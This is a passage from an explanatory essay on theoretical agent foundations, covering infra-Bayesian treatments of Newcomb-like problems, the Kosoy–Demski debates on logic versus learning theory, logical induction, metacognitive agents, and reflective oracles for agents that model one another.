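The device works only if the agent has some chance of exposing a false prediction. It fails in one version of the transparent Newcomb's problem, where the player can see into both boxes before choosing. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the first box only if it predicts that the player would take that box alone on seeing it full. A player who would do so finds the box full and leaves with the money.

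Now suppose this player would take both boxes on seeing the first one empty, and Murphy has Omega wrongly predict that the player would also take both on seeing it full. Omega leaves the box empty, so the player takes both and gets $1,000. The player never sees a full box, so nothing ever contradicts the prediction. A player who would take both boxes in either case is also guaranteed $1,000.

The hypothesis therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer either policy, although in the actual game one earns a million dollars and the other earns a thousand. So an agent can have no infra-Bayesian regret and still earn only a thousand dollars.

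Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens to an agent must not depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines a problem as pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any other policy π is also optimal if π* would take the same actions as π in every history that π can produce.

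The transparent game fails the test. A player who always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty first box, and an optimal policy can also take both when the first box is empty. The two policies then make the same choices throughout that player's history, but always taking both boxes earns $999,000 less than the optimal policy.

In a pseudocausal problem, any family of policies that becomes optimal under the hypothesis as the agent gives more weight to the future provably becomes optimal for the original problem too. Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal. So is a different transparent game, in which Omega leaves the first box empty only if it predicts that the player would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the first box if it is empty and both if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. If Murphy chooses a false prediction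 here, the player sees an empty box and takes it alone, which contradicts the prediction.

An agent of this kind can thus prevent a bad situation by being willing to make it worse for itself, but it can't bring about a good situation by being willing to give something up there, at least if Omega never errs.

The problem becomes manageable if Omega sometimes errs. Suppose that in 1% of rounds Omega fills the box even though it predicts that the player would take both. A player who takes the full box alone can then sometimes contradict a false prediction. The two policies still tie in a single round. Over many rounds, Murphy finds it harder to keep up a false prediction, because the chance that the player never sees a full box falls to 37% after 100 rounds and to less than 1% after 500. In the long run, the player's best policy is to take the full box alone.

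Kosoy described two ways to handle a perfect Omega, and called both "a little hacky". The first gives situations that can't arise an infinitely small probability, which greatly complicates the mathematics. The second makes the agent's actions slightly random, so that a false prediction about what it intends to do always has some chance of being revealed. Learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway, which might justify the second method, but she wasn't sure.

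She also thought that pseudocausality might be a good enough standard of fairness for problems, but wouldn't say so definitively. Some standard is necessary, since anyone can invent a problem that punishes a particular agent just for being that agent. Yudkowsky had proposed that a problem is fair if the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on the algorithm it uses to decide.

The transparent game seems fair, since the player only has to be someone who would leave $1,000 behind in exchange for a million. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* grants that functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, gives the best advice there too. The paper's argument for infra-Bayesianism is that one can run the theory as code in an agent that learns. The failure matters less than it might seem because real predictors make mistakes, but if Omega errs only once in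 a million rounds, the agent needs something like a million rounds to gain much from those mistakes.

### A predictor weaker than the agent

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has far more computing power than Omega and can work out what Omega has predicted. Omega may still predict well by reasoning about the kind of program the agent is. An agent that starts by calculating the prediction knows what is in the first box before it chooses, so it sees no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Omega can foresee this, so it puts nothing in the first box. A less powerful agent that couldn't calculate the prediction might have won $1 million.

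Demski raised this problem in 2019 to test Kosoy's claims, and suspected that her agent might never settle on one choice. While it was taking both boxes, it would shift toward the hypothesis that taking one pays more, and while it was taking one, it would shift toward the hypothesis that taking both pays more.

Kosoy's answer depended on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent is powerful enough to model it completely. The agent will then know that taking one box for long enough makes the predictor fill that box, so it will take only one. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does, the agent will end up taking both boxes.

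This answer assumes a patient agent, which is why Demski brought up the player who cares far more about today. Suppose Omega expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 at the next encounter, so an agent that values the next encounter at less than a thousandth of this one takes both. Kosoy defended that choice and added that if the agent could make a commitment visible to the predictor, it would take both boxes now and commit to taking one next time.

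She also explained why this case didn't trouble her. The agents that interest her start out ignorant and need time to learn, and learning is worthwhile only if they care about the future. She therefore studies what happens as an agent becomes more and more patient. She doesn't hold the agent's patience fixed and study how well it eventually does, because an agent that cares mostly about the next thousand years gains little from doing well a million years from now.

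Even a patient agent takes both boxes in the last encounter if it knows that it will never meet a predictor again, because no future reward depends on its choice. Even a weak predictor can predict this, so it leaves the first box empty. Demski pointed out that this problem extends to earlier rounds. If the agent will take both boxes in round ten whatever happens, taking one box in round nine gains it nothing in round ten, so it takes both boxes in round nine too, and so on back towards the first round. In the worst case, the agent earns $10,000 over ten rounds, while a predictable one-boxer would have earned $10,000,000.

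Demski also imagined that the agent and the predictor have time to think before the first round, and that the predictor is likely to be right even in that round because it can study the agent's code. Kosoy doubted that this was coherent, because an agent with much more computing power than the predictor could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it.

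### Deciding before thinking too hard

Demski's own solution was for the agent to decide early. A slow predictor can follow only the beginning of the agent's reasoning. If the agent settles on one box within the first few steps and sticks to it, the predictor can see this and fill the box.

The agent would practise on smaller problems, as Demski had suggested, and learn from them that deciding early is a good idea. It would spend the first part of its thinking time on randomly chosen problems, treating each as a separate game. If it noticed too late that being predictable helps, its best option would probably be to take both boxes.

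Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and showed how a learning agent could achieve something similar in repeated play. She treated Newcomb's problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which taking one box and filling the box both count as cooperating. Her agent can run programs to help it think. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's entire internal state, including its random bits, and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program too computationally demanding for the predictor to copy. If the simulation fails, the predictor might assume that the agent will defect.

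The agent can then learn the imprecise hypothesis that the predictor cooperates if the agent cooperates and runs no computationally intensive programs. In the dollar version, acting this way guarantees $1,000,000 a round. If there is no way to exploit the predictor, the agent can't do better, so it converges to cooperation.

The agent might also learn exactly how the predictor's output depends on the agent's state. This wouldn't change its behaviour, although the same knowledge leads the powerful agent to take both boxes. The more detailed hypothesis doesn't predict what state the agent will be in, and in the worst case that state makes the predictor defect, so the hypothesis guarantees only $1,000. The payment hypothesis has no effect in XOR blackmail for the same reason.

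The construction depends on the unusual assumption that the agent's prior includes hypotheses in which running a program has side effects in the world. Kosoy thinks this is realistic, since a computer is a physical object, but it gives the agent more possibilities to rule out. She suggested a prior that favours hypotheses with few side effects.

### Whether a one-off problem is a fair test

By the end of the exchange, Kosoy and Demski agreed that a patient agent that meets a predictor many times can learn to take one box, even if the predictor is weak. They also agreed that some predictors are so weak that the agent should ignore them. Demski was also willing to drop the purely logical versions of the problem as requirements and use versions about learning instead.

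They still disagreed about an agent that meets the predictor only once. Kosoy asks how this agent could know that the predictor is accurate. If it learned this by meeting many similar predictors, it also learned that taking one box makes them cooperate, and the problem is no longer a one-off. If it didn't, she sees no reason to demand that it act as if it had. Demski thinks the agent could learn that the predictor is accurate by reasoning about similar cases, without ever meeting a predictor, and that a good theory of rationality should explain how.

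Yudkowsky's standard of fairness gives Kosoy some support. In her construction, an agent that takes one box gets the million if it decides without running an expensive program, but may find the box empty if it runs the program first. It does the same thing with the boxes either way, so the results differ because of how it reached the decision. On the other hand, running a program is also something that an agent does when it is part of the world, since thinking takes time and energy and leaves traces that others can observe.

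Vladimir Nesov, who joined the discussion, leaned towards Kosoy's view that the logical version isn't fair but thought that version held an important clue. If a predictor responds to manipulation by scheming, it has become another agent with its own aims. To remain a predictor, it may have to give up when the agent becomes too complicated to follow, as the one in Kosoy's construction does.

Even if practice in the agent's head counts as experience, a bound on total regret over a thousand practice problems doesn't rule out a bad mistake on the one real problem, unless the agent has reason to think that the real problem resembles the others. That reason has to come from the prior or from a theory of how to generalize. Kosoy's results solve the repeated problem under her stated assumptions, but the one-off problem remains open for anyone who considers it fair.

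### The five and the ten again

The five-and-ten problem doesn't arise in its original form if counterfactuals are basic to the agent's hypotheses, because the agent no longer chooses by deducing its own action. Each hypothesis assigns a value to every policy, and one that describes the game correctly assigns $5 to taking the five and $10 to taking the ten.

The spurious proof relies on the rule that a false premise implies anything. The infra-Bayesian theory adds a further safeguard by counting a contradiction as the best possible outcome. If a hypothesis ruled out the agent's taking the ten, taking it would look more attractive, so the agent could never reject the ten merely because it expected not to take it.

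The agent can still be wrong about the bill in the ordinary way, for example by thinking that the ten is counterfeit. In a repeated game, it can find out by taking the ten once, at a cost of at most $5. If it chooses only once, it has to rely on its prior, and with a bad enough prior it will take the five.

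## Whether reasoning about mathematics and computation needs logic

Demski's answer to the one-off Newcomb's problem relies on an agent that gets better by thinking, without new observations. Standard probability theory cannot represent such an agent. MIRI's researchers responded with a method for assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal logic. Kosoy agrees that agents need beliefs about mathematics and computation, but doubts that these beliefs require formal logic.

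### Facts that thinking can settle

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program can be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss she hasn't seen, in which case she has to look at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and she hasn't done the calculation. The second kind of uncertainty, which she can resolve just by thinking, is called logical uncertainty.

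Probability theory can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit of π. It has a rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. In logic, a true mathematical statement follows from any statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 7". Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be equally certain about the digit, so a perfect Bayesian already knows every digit of π. One could apply the rule only to implications that somebody has proved, but then another rule has to assign the probabilities until a proof is found.

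Logical uncertainty is also a problem of non-realizability. No algorithm can determine what every program outputs, so no hypothesis an agent can compute with is exactly true.

### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. Each day a theorem prover announces more theorems, the reasoner sets its prices, and traders buy or sell at those prices. A trader is any program that computes its orders in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

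Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5. After that, each share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader exploits the market if, across the possibilities that the announced theorems haven't yet ruled out, there is a limit to what it could lose but no limit to what it could gain. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

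Traders can profit without determining which statements are true. If a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be guaranteed a dollar. A trader is therefore something like an imprecise hypothesis, since it captures one regularity and may leave the rest unspecified.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day n, their algorithm combines the first n traders on a list of all efficient traders into one, capping each trader's losses and giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1, the combined trader never gains more than a dollar in total. If any one trader could profit without limit, the combined trader would too, because the others' losses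 are capped. So no trader on the list can exploit the market.

The search for prices could fail if traders reacted too abruptly. For example, a sentence could state that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and worth a dollar. Otherwise it is false and worthless. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would never stop trading, whatever the price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change, so a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

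One of their theorems shows how the market can assign high probability to true statements long before the theorem prover proves them. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves it for a particular input, but a run on input n takes 2^n days, which is about a trillion days for input 40. Once the market has learned the pattern, it gives "the output for input 40 is 0, 1 or 2" a probability close to 1 by day 40. If it kept underpricing such statements, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and repeat this forever.

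If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the market also comes to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being a 7. In the long run, its prices settle and become consistent with one another. It also mostly trusts its own later beliefs, which bears on whether an agent can trust a successor.

### What the market leaves out

No logical inductor has a computable deadline for pricing theorems close to a dollar. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any price below a dollar, and compute a day after which the theorem's price would always stay above that level. One could then test whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the statement's price ever misses one of these deadlines. If the statement is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below a dollar and eventually misses a deadline.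 This procedure would determine whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do.

The algorithm is also too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues mention its "abysmal runtime" and compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is useful as an ideal rather than as a tool. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that the algorithm's belief updates aren't very transparent, so there may be a more principled account of how each belief should change. There is also no obvious way to focus the algorithm on one question, such as a conjecture that matters for a decision.

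Logical induction also doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false could give a sensible answer about elliptic curves. Once the theorem was proved, any answer was logically valid, because a false premise implies everything. An agent that will take the ten faces the same difficulty when it asks what would happen if it took the five. Until that premise is disproved, a logical inductor's answers are probably reasonable. In the long run, however, the probability it assigns to the false premise falls to zero, so its probabilities conditional on that premise are not guaranteed to be sensible.

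Logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can form sensible beliefs about mathematics in the long run, even if none of its traders encodes the whole truth. This solves one part of the embedded agent's problem, but it does not address how to act on those beliefs or how to form them in time.

### Learning chess by thinking

In a 2019 exchange, Demski and Kosoy debated whether advanced agents would need anything like logic. According to Demski, an agent that ultimately wants reward can try out strategies and keep the ones that earn the most reward, but it gets much more feedback by also predicting what it will see next, and getting better at prediction somehow makes it better at acting. He argued that reasoning is a third kind of practice that helps for the same reason. An agent can learn a lot by watching a situation before it acts, and it should also be able to learn a lot by thinking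 before it sees the situation.

The main example is chess, where someone who knows the rules can improve by working through imaginary games, with progress limited by thinking time rather than by the number of real games played. Such an agent can make many attempts in its head before its first real one. It can also test its methods of reasoning on programs it can run, then apply the methods that work to programs that would take too long to run.

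Demski added a condition from Jack Gallagher. A theorist can judge an agent by its results over a sequence of similar problems, but shouldn't give the agent that sequence. Otherwise the theorist has already done the hard part, deciding which imaginary problems resemble the real one. Demski admitted to cheating in this way in an earlier proposal, which picked the strategy with the best average record on a training sequence.

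Kosoy wanted to know exactly what advantage an agent gets from making up mathematical puzzles. She said there are natural models that show how prediction leads to higher reward, but she knew of none for logic and would be very interested to see one. She also doubted that proving theorems about programs too long to run would lead to anything both practical and better than a simpler method without logic. Demski replied that the agent would instead practise on programs it could run, and Kosoy agreed that this idea had merit.

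They also disagreed about what logical induction had achieved. Demski thought it explained how a mathematician can reasonably believe a conjecture before there is a proof, and that a theory can be valuable for such an insight even if it doesn't improve any regret bound. Demski conceded that people can't be doing anything that requires so much computation, so there is still something to understand. Kosoy said that logical induction had helped move her away from strict Bayesianism and towards incomplete models, but she didn't think logic was the important part.

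Kosoy gave an example in which thinking time replaces repeated play without any theorem proving. Two players each submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each program receives the other's code and must always have an answer ready, because the game has a small chance of ending at every step. One good program starts by cooperating, simulates its opponent and then copies the opponent's answer.

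Suppose two players meet only once, but their programs have time to respond to each other. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5. If the game has a 0.1% chance of ending at each step and the copying program takes 50 steps to react, a program that always defects has about a 5% chance of getting 5. It averages about 1.2, whereas a second copying program would get 3. When the chance of ending is small enough, neither player can gain by replacing the copying program with another.

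Demski's chess example is convincing evidence that agents can learn by thinking. It is weaker evidence that they need logic, because an agent can think through imaginary games by running programs. Kosoy's demand for a precise benefit is also fair, but Demski's failure to state one in 2019 doesn't show that none exists, and Kosoy later suggested one herself.

### An agent with a computer

Kosoy's alternative is an agent connected to a computer. As well as acting on the outside world, it can run any program on the computer for a limited time and observe the output. It decides which programs are worth running. She first called this Turing reinforcement learning and later renamed such agents metacognitive agents. The agent starts out expecting programs to behave consistently, and it can form hypotheses that refer to them, such as "this part of the world behaves like program P".

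Her main example involves a short, slow program and a long, fast one. Suppose, for illustration, that each day the agent sees a number and has one minute to forecast where a light will appear. Program P₁ computes the right position from the number. It is 20 bits long but takes an hour to run. Program P₂ always gives the same answer as P₁ and takes one second, but it is 2,000 bits long. Suppose also that learning a hypothesis takes about one example per bit.

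| What the agent learns | Days of watching the light | Practice runs on the computer | Can it forecast in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light follows P₁ | 20 | None | No |
| The light follows P₂ | 2,000 | None | Yes |
| The light follows P₁, and P₁ always agrees with P₂ | 20 | 2,000 | Yes |

After 20 days, the agent knows the rule but can't use it, because P₁ takes an hour to run. To learn P₂ from the light alone, it would have to watch for more than five years. Instead it can run both programs on practice numbers in its spare time and learn that they agree. This takes about 83 days of computing and doesn't require a formal proof that the two programs are equivalent.

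In chess, P₁ might be a slow, deep search based on the rules, and P₂ a large collection of rules of thumb that finds the same moves almost instantly. The player needs few observations to learn the rules and works out the rest by thinking.

Kosoy proposed formalizing this as a requirement that the agent be able to learn any combination of a physical hypothesis and a mathematical one. The number of physical observations it needs should depend only on how complex the physical hypothesis is, and the number of computations only on how complex the mathematical hypothesis is. This turns Demski's idea of learning before the first real try into a property that one could prove a learning agent has. It also meets Gallagher's condition, because the agent picks its own practice problems.

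The example assumes that the agent can find P₂, although there are 2^2,000 strings of that length. A useful theorem would need a class of hypotheses with enough structure to make the search manageable. The agent should also pick its practice numbers at random. Kosoy points out that if an agent picks them predictably, then in the worst case the programs behave differently on exactly the numbers it tests, so it learns nothing about the rest.

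### What separates the two approaches

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy allows that logical induction might turn out to have a useful role in metacognitive agents, but makes four objections to it as it stands:

- Its guarantee is about beliefs, whereas she wants a guarantee about how well the agent achieves its goals in the outside world.
- It promises success only in the long run, with no useful rates, and learning from a fixed sequence of theorems is bound to be extremely inefficient. A metacognitive agent should choose which programs to run.
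- It largely ignores the cost of computation.
- It doesn't use what it has learned to improve the way it learns.

Garrabrant and colleagues conceded much of this in 2016, when they called their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical and noted that it doesn't make decisions. They were trying to find out what good reasoning about mathematics is. The objections show that an embedded agent needs more than this, but they don't show that Garrabrant and colleagues' answer was wrong.

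Logical induction lacks useful convergence rates partly because its scope is so broad. It must eventually assign a probability close to 1 to every theorem, however hard the theorem is to prove. Kosoy would not require an agent to learn anything about programs that never finish. No amount of experience would be enough to test a claim about what such a program will output, because the agent would have to keep running it forever.

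This restriction rules out some ordinary mathematics. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, a metacognitive agent could learn to expect one of these outputs on any input that it might actually check. But the restriction excludes the statement that this holds for every input, because that means a search for an exception would never end. The market prices both kinds of statement. Demski saw no natural boundary between questions that a computation can settle and questions that it can't, and worried that any restriction might exclude something worth learning from.

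Kosoy's restriction seems to be a small drawback for an agent that has to act, since the agent will only ever meet finitely many inputs. It is a bigger drawback for someone who wants to explain how mathematicians judge a general conjecture to be probable, because logical induction still explains that better.

The market itself has proved useful for agents that act. In 2019 Kosoy wasn't sure that this way of forecasting mattered, since a reinforcement learner could prepare for the worst case. In 2025 she and Appel used a similar market to prove regret bounds for imprecise hypotheses. Their bettors trade on what the agent will observe instead of on logical sentences, which supports her view that logic wasn't the essential part. The result also shows that MIRI's work on logic produced a method that learning theory could use.

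### Logic as something to be discovered

Kosoy later softened her opposition to logic. She had opposed it partly because it often deals with infinite things that nobody could observe, which she considers a philosophical error. She then noticed that her own theory was starting to look like a logic. Its metacognitive agents have beliefs about what programs output, which are beliefs about mathematical facts, and its imprecise hypotheses have logical relations to one another.

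For example, when hypotheses are represented by credal sets, one hypothesis implies another if the first set lies inside the second. "Both hypotheses are true" corresponds to the overlap of the two sets, and "one or the other is true" corresponds to the smallest convex set that contains both.

There is no general way to say "not". Suppose a hypothesis allows a coin's chance of heads to be anything from 40% to 60%. Its opposite would have to allow 20% and 80% and exclude 50%. But a convex set that contains 20% and 80% must also contain 50%, which is an equal mixture of the two. Kosoy therefore suggested that the result might be a kind of intuitionistic logic, in which one can't assume that every statement is either true or false. She expected it to be constructive, meaning that it deals only with things one can build or compute.

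Kosoy hoped that learning theory would reveal which logic intelligent agents need, so that theorists wouldn't have to guess one in advance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes one attempt, infra-Bayesian logic, which combines logic with imprecise probability. Because of technical difficulties, the meaning of its sentences is only partly defined. A simpler version is fully defined but seems less natural for describing what a learner might believe. Both sides may therefore end up with a logic, although Kosoy would accept one only if it followed from what a learner needs.

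### Theorems and sketches

The theorems in Kosoy's 2025 papers are about learners that don't run programs. The work on metacognitive agents so far consists of definitions, some borrowed results and several conjectures. A later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes the programme's slow progress to a shortage of competent researchers, with more problems ready to work on than people to work on them.

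The most useful borrowed results are about automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton could read a program's text and predict its output without running it. For example, it could recognize that any program beginning "if 2 + 2 = 4, output 0" will output 0. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton by testing it on particular inputs, and by proposing an automaton and requesting an input on which the proposal fails. The number of these queries grows only as a fixed power of the number of states.

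A metacognitive agent can answer questions of the first kind by running a program. It has no one to answer questions of the second kind, but it may not need anyone. If its task is to predict the output of one program after another, each wrong prediction gives it an input on which its proposal fails. It therefore makes a limited number of mistakes, however many programs it faces. Logical induction lacks a bound of this sort. However, the bound assumes that some automaton describes the programs' outputs exactly, and no automaton does this for all programs. The bound would have to be extended to imprecise hypotheses before it could help an agent that reasons about computation in general.

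Kosoy has also defined regret for these agents. Her definition requires an agent to benefit from a mathematical fact once it has had enough opportunity to learn it. A weaker standard would ignore the agent's beliefs about programs and require only what its hypotheses guarantee about the outside world. This is too easy, because an agent can often do better by running programs. A stronger standard would compare the agent with one that already knows every program's output, but that is usually impossible to meet and leads back to agents like AIXI.

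Kosoy also defined self-improvement in a 2023 talk. If a belief about computations is true, the agent should be able to learn it and use it to learn other things faster. A standard fixed-point theorem shows that the agent can form the hypothesis "the belief computed by this program is true", even if that belief refers to itself. She has not shown that any efficient agent meets the definition.

Kosoy also conjectures that such a learner would never run out of interesting mathematics. For any true hypothesis about programs, there is a more informative one, but it may only add a memorized fact. Even a single fact can produce infinitely many predictions. For example, an agent that has learned that 2 + 2 = 4 can predict every program that starts by checking this. Her conjecture is therefore that for every true hypothesis such an agent could hold, there is a better one that it couldn't reach by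 memorizing finitely many facts. She thinks this is very probably true but hasn't proved it.

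## Whether agents can model themselves and one another

When an agent runs a program to see what it does, the program doesn't usually run the agent in return, but another agent might. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's code, and each has to put down a coin showing heads or tails. Alice wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins a dollar from Alice if they differ.

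Alice plans to run Bob's program to see which side of his coin he will show, then show the same side. Bob plans to run Alice's program and show the opposite side. So Alice starts a copy of Bob, which starts a copy of Alice, and so on. No copy can finish until the copy it started has finished, so neither player ever shows a coin.

More computing power only produces more copies. The players could stop after a fixed number of levels and let the innermost copy guess, but their definite predictions cannot both be right. The coins match if Alice predicts Bob's correctly and differ if Bob predicts Alice's correctly.

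### A list that must include its own users

If the game repeats, Alice could try to learn Bob's policy from his moves instead of simulating him. This requires a grain of truth, meaning that her prior gives positive probability to Bob's actual policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about endlessly repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see every move. If every player in such a game has a grain of truth and plays the best policy given its beliefs, play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its policy alone.

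The condition is hard to meet. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that Bob shows heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, and Bob believes the same about her. Alice's best policy is to show whichever side Bob has shown more often, while Bob's is to show whichever side Alice has shown less often. Neither policy has a fixed rate of heads, so neither player's hypotheses include what the other is doing.

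Adding Alice's policy to Bob's list gives Bob a reason to keep track of his own past moves, because they may determine hers. His best policy therefore changes, and Alice's list is out of date again. Adding his new policy to her list changes her best policy in turn. To escape this loop, a list must already contain the best policies of players who use that same list. AIXI's list doesn't, because it leaves out worlds that contain another AIXI.

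### Randomizing where the loop closes

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

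That last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. If the probability were above ½, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below ½, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly ½, and the oracle must answer by tossing a fair coin.

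The same reasoning solves the coin game. Alice asks whether Bob is more likely to show heads than tails and shows the likelier side. Bob asks the same about Alice and shows the less likely side. If Bob leaned towards heads, Alice would always show heads, so Bob would always show tails, a contradiction. Every other case leads to a similar contradiction unless both players show heads exactly half the time, which is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

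Alice can estimate Bob's probability without running his program. She asks about different values of p, halving the range each time, so ten questions give her the probability to within about a thousandth.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used them to construct a list of environments, some of which contain other agents that use the same list. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can keep revising its guess at each answer so that the guesses approach the right one, although it can never determine how close they are.

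Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Their serious reservation is that it has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

A reader of Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 posts noticed that reflective AIXI also conflicts with some of what they say about embedded agents, because it learns by ordinary Bayesian updating and isn't short of resources. The reader suggested that "a theory of rationality for embedded agents" could mean either a theory that applies to agents as powerful as the theory's own ideal or one that applies to agents of arbitrarily low power. The theory of reflective AIXI explains why reflective AIXI is a good design, but it can't be used to judge whether some real robot is.

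### The shared oracle

The main objection is that all the agents must consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this also applies to their own construction, and describe the result as a "precomputed consistency" among the agents.

The coin game has only one equilibrium, so it doesn't show the difficulty. Suppose Alice and Bob are driving towards each other on a narrow road. Each asks a reflective oracle whether the other is more likely to keep left or right, then keeps to the same side. One oracle could predict without contradiction that both will keep left, and another that both will keep right. If Alice consults the first and Bob the second, they will crash, even though each confidently expects to pass safely.

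With a shared oracle they can't crash in this way, because the oracle in effect fixes an equilibrium before they meet. Two agents could share a limit-computable oracle by running the same program to approximate it, but somebody has to give them both that program. Kosoy asks how the player in Newcomb's problem came to believe that the predictor is accurate. One can also ask how Alice came to know which oracle Bob uses. If they use different oracles, his policy may not be on her list.

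### Predicting one's own actions

Reflective AIXI can predict agents like itself, but it still treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. The most direct way to remove this separation is to treat the agent's whole history of actions and observations as one sequence to predict. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It models this sequence with a simplicity-weighted mixture of programs, then predicts what it would observe next given each possible action.

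They tested it on the simplest environment they could think of, in which each observation copies the action just before it. Ordinary AIXI includes this environment among its hypotheses and learns it. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never converges to the right prediction, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of observations falls to zero.

This failure has the same source as the trouble with odd and even bits described earlier. "Each observation copies the action" isn't a distribution over the combined sequence, because it doesn't specify the actions. To turn it into a distribution, the agent has to add a theory of its own behaviour, but the theorem assumes that an adversary chooses actions that no program can generate. Ordinary AIXI avoids the problem because its hypotheses never assign probabilities to its actions. So a dualistic agent already uses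 partial descriptions of the world, which leave out the agent itself.

Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial repair, which is to rescale the mixture's probabilities so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less because some programs get stuck and never produce another bit. If the mixture gives 60% to a 1 and 20% to a 0, for instance, rescaling changes these to 75% and 25%. With rescaling, the mixture learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but they haven't settled the question. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make it fail. They therefore proved that prediction can fail under hostile conditions, but the agent might still behave well in ordinary ones.

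### Agents that might be copies

Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, independently developed the same idea, but they ensured that the agent's hypotheses include the true one. Each hypothesis of their embedded Bayesian agent is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. After each step the agent updates on its action as well as its observation, so its own actions can be evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents.

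Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The game repeats, but each agent cares only about the current round, so under standard game theory it should defect every time.

Let β be the probability, in the agent's view, that the other player is a copy, and let c be the chance that an unrelated player cooperates. A copy does whatever the agent does, so the expected payoffs are

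cooperate: 2β + 2c(1 − β)

defect: β + (1 + 2c)(1 − β).

Cooperating is better by 2β − 1, whatever c is, so the agent cooperates once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

It can reach that point through defection. Two unrelated players will both defect for several rounds only if each happens to have a policy that does so, whereas two copies share a single policy, so only that one has to. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% probability that it faces a copy, that 5% of policies, by prior weight, always defect against a defector, and that half of the remaining weight stops defecting after each round.

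| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Prior weight of policies that defect throughout | Probability of facing a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 53% | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 29% | 28% | Defect |
| 3 | 17% | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 11% | 50.4% | Cooperate |

Both agents make this calculation, so both switch to cooperating for good in the fifth round. If they had started with a probability below about 4.8%, they would have defected forever, because the 5% of policies that always defect would have remained a good enough explanation.

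Meulemans and colleagues justify a high starting probability by simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents needs about half as long a description as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that any simplicity-weighted prior of the usual type links an agent's own policy to its environment in this way, whichever programming language defines simplicity.

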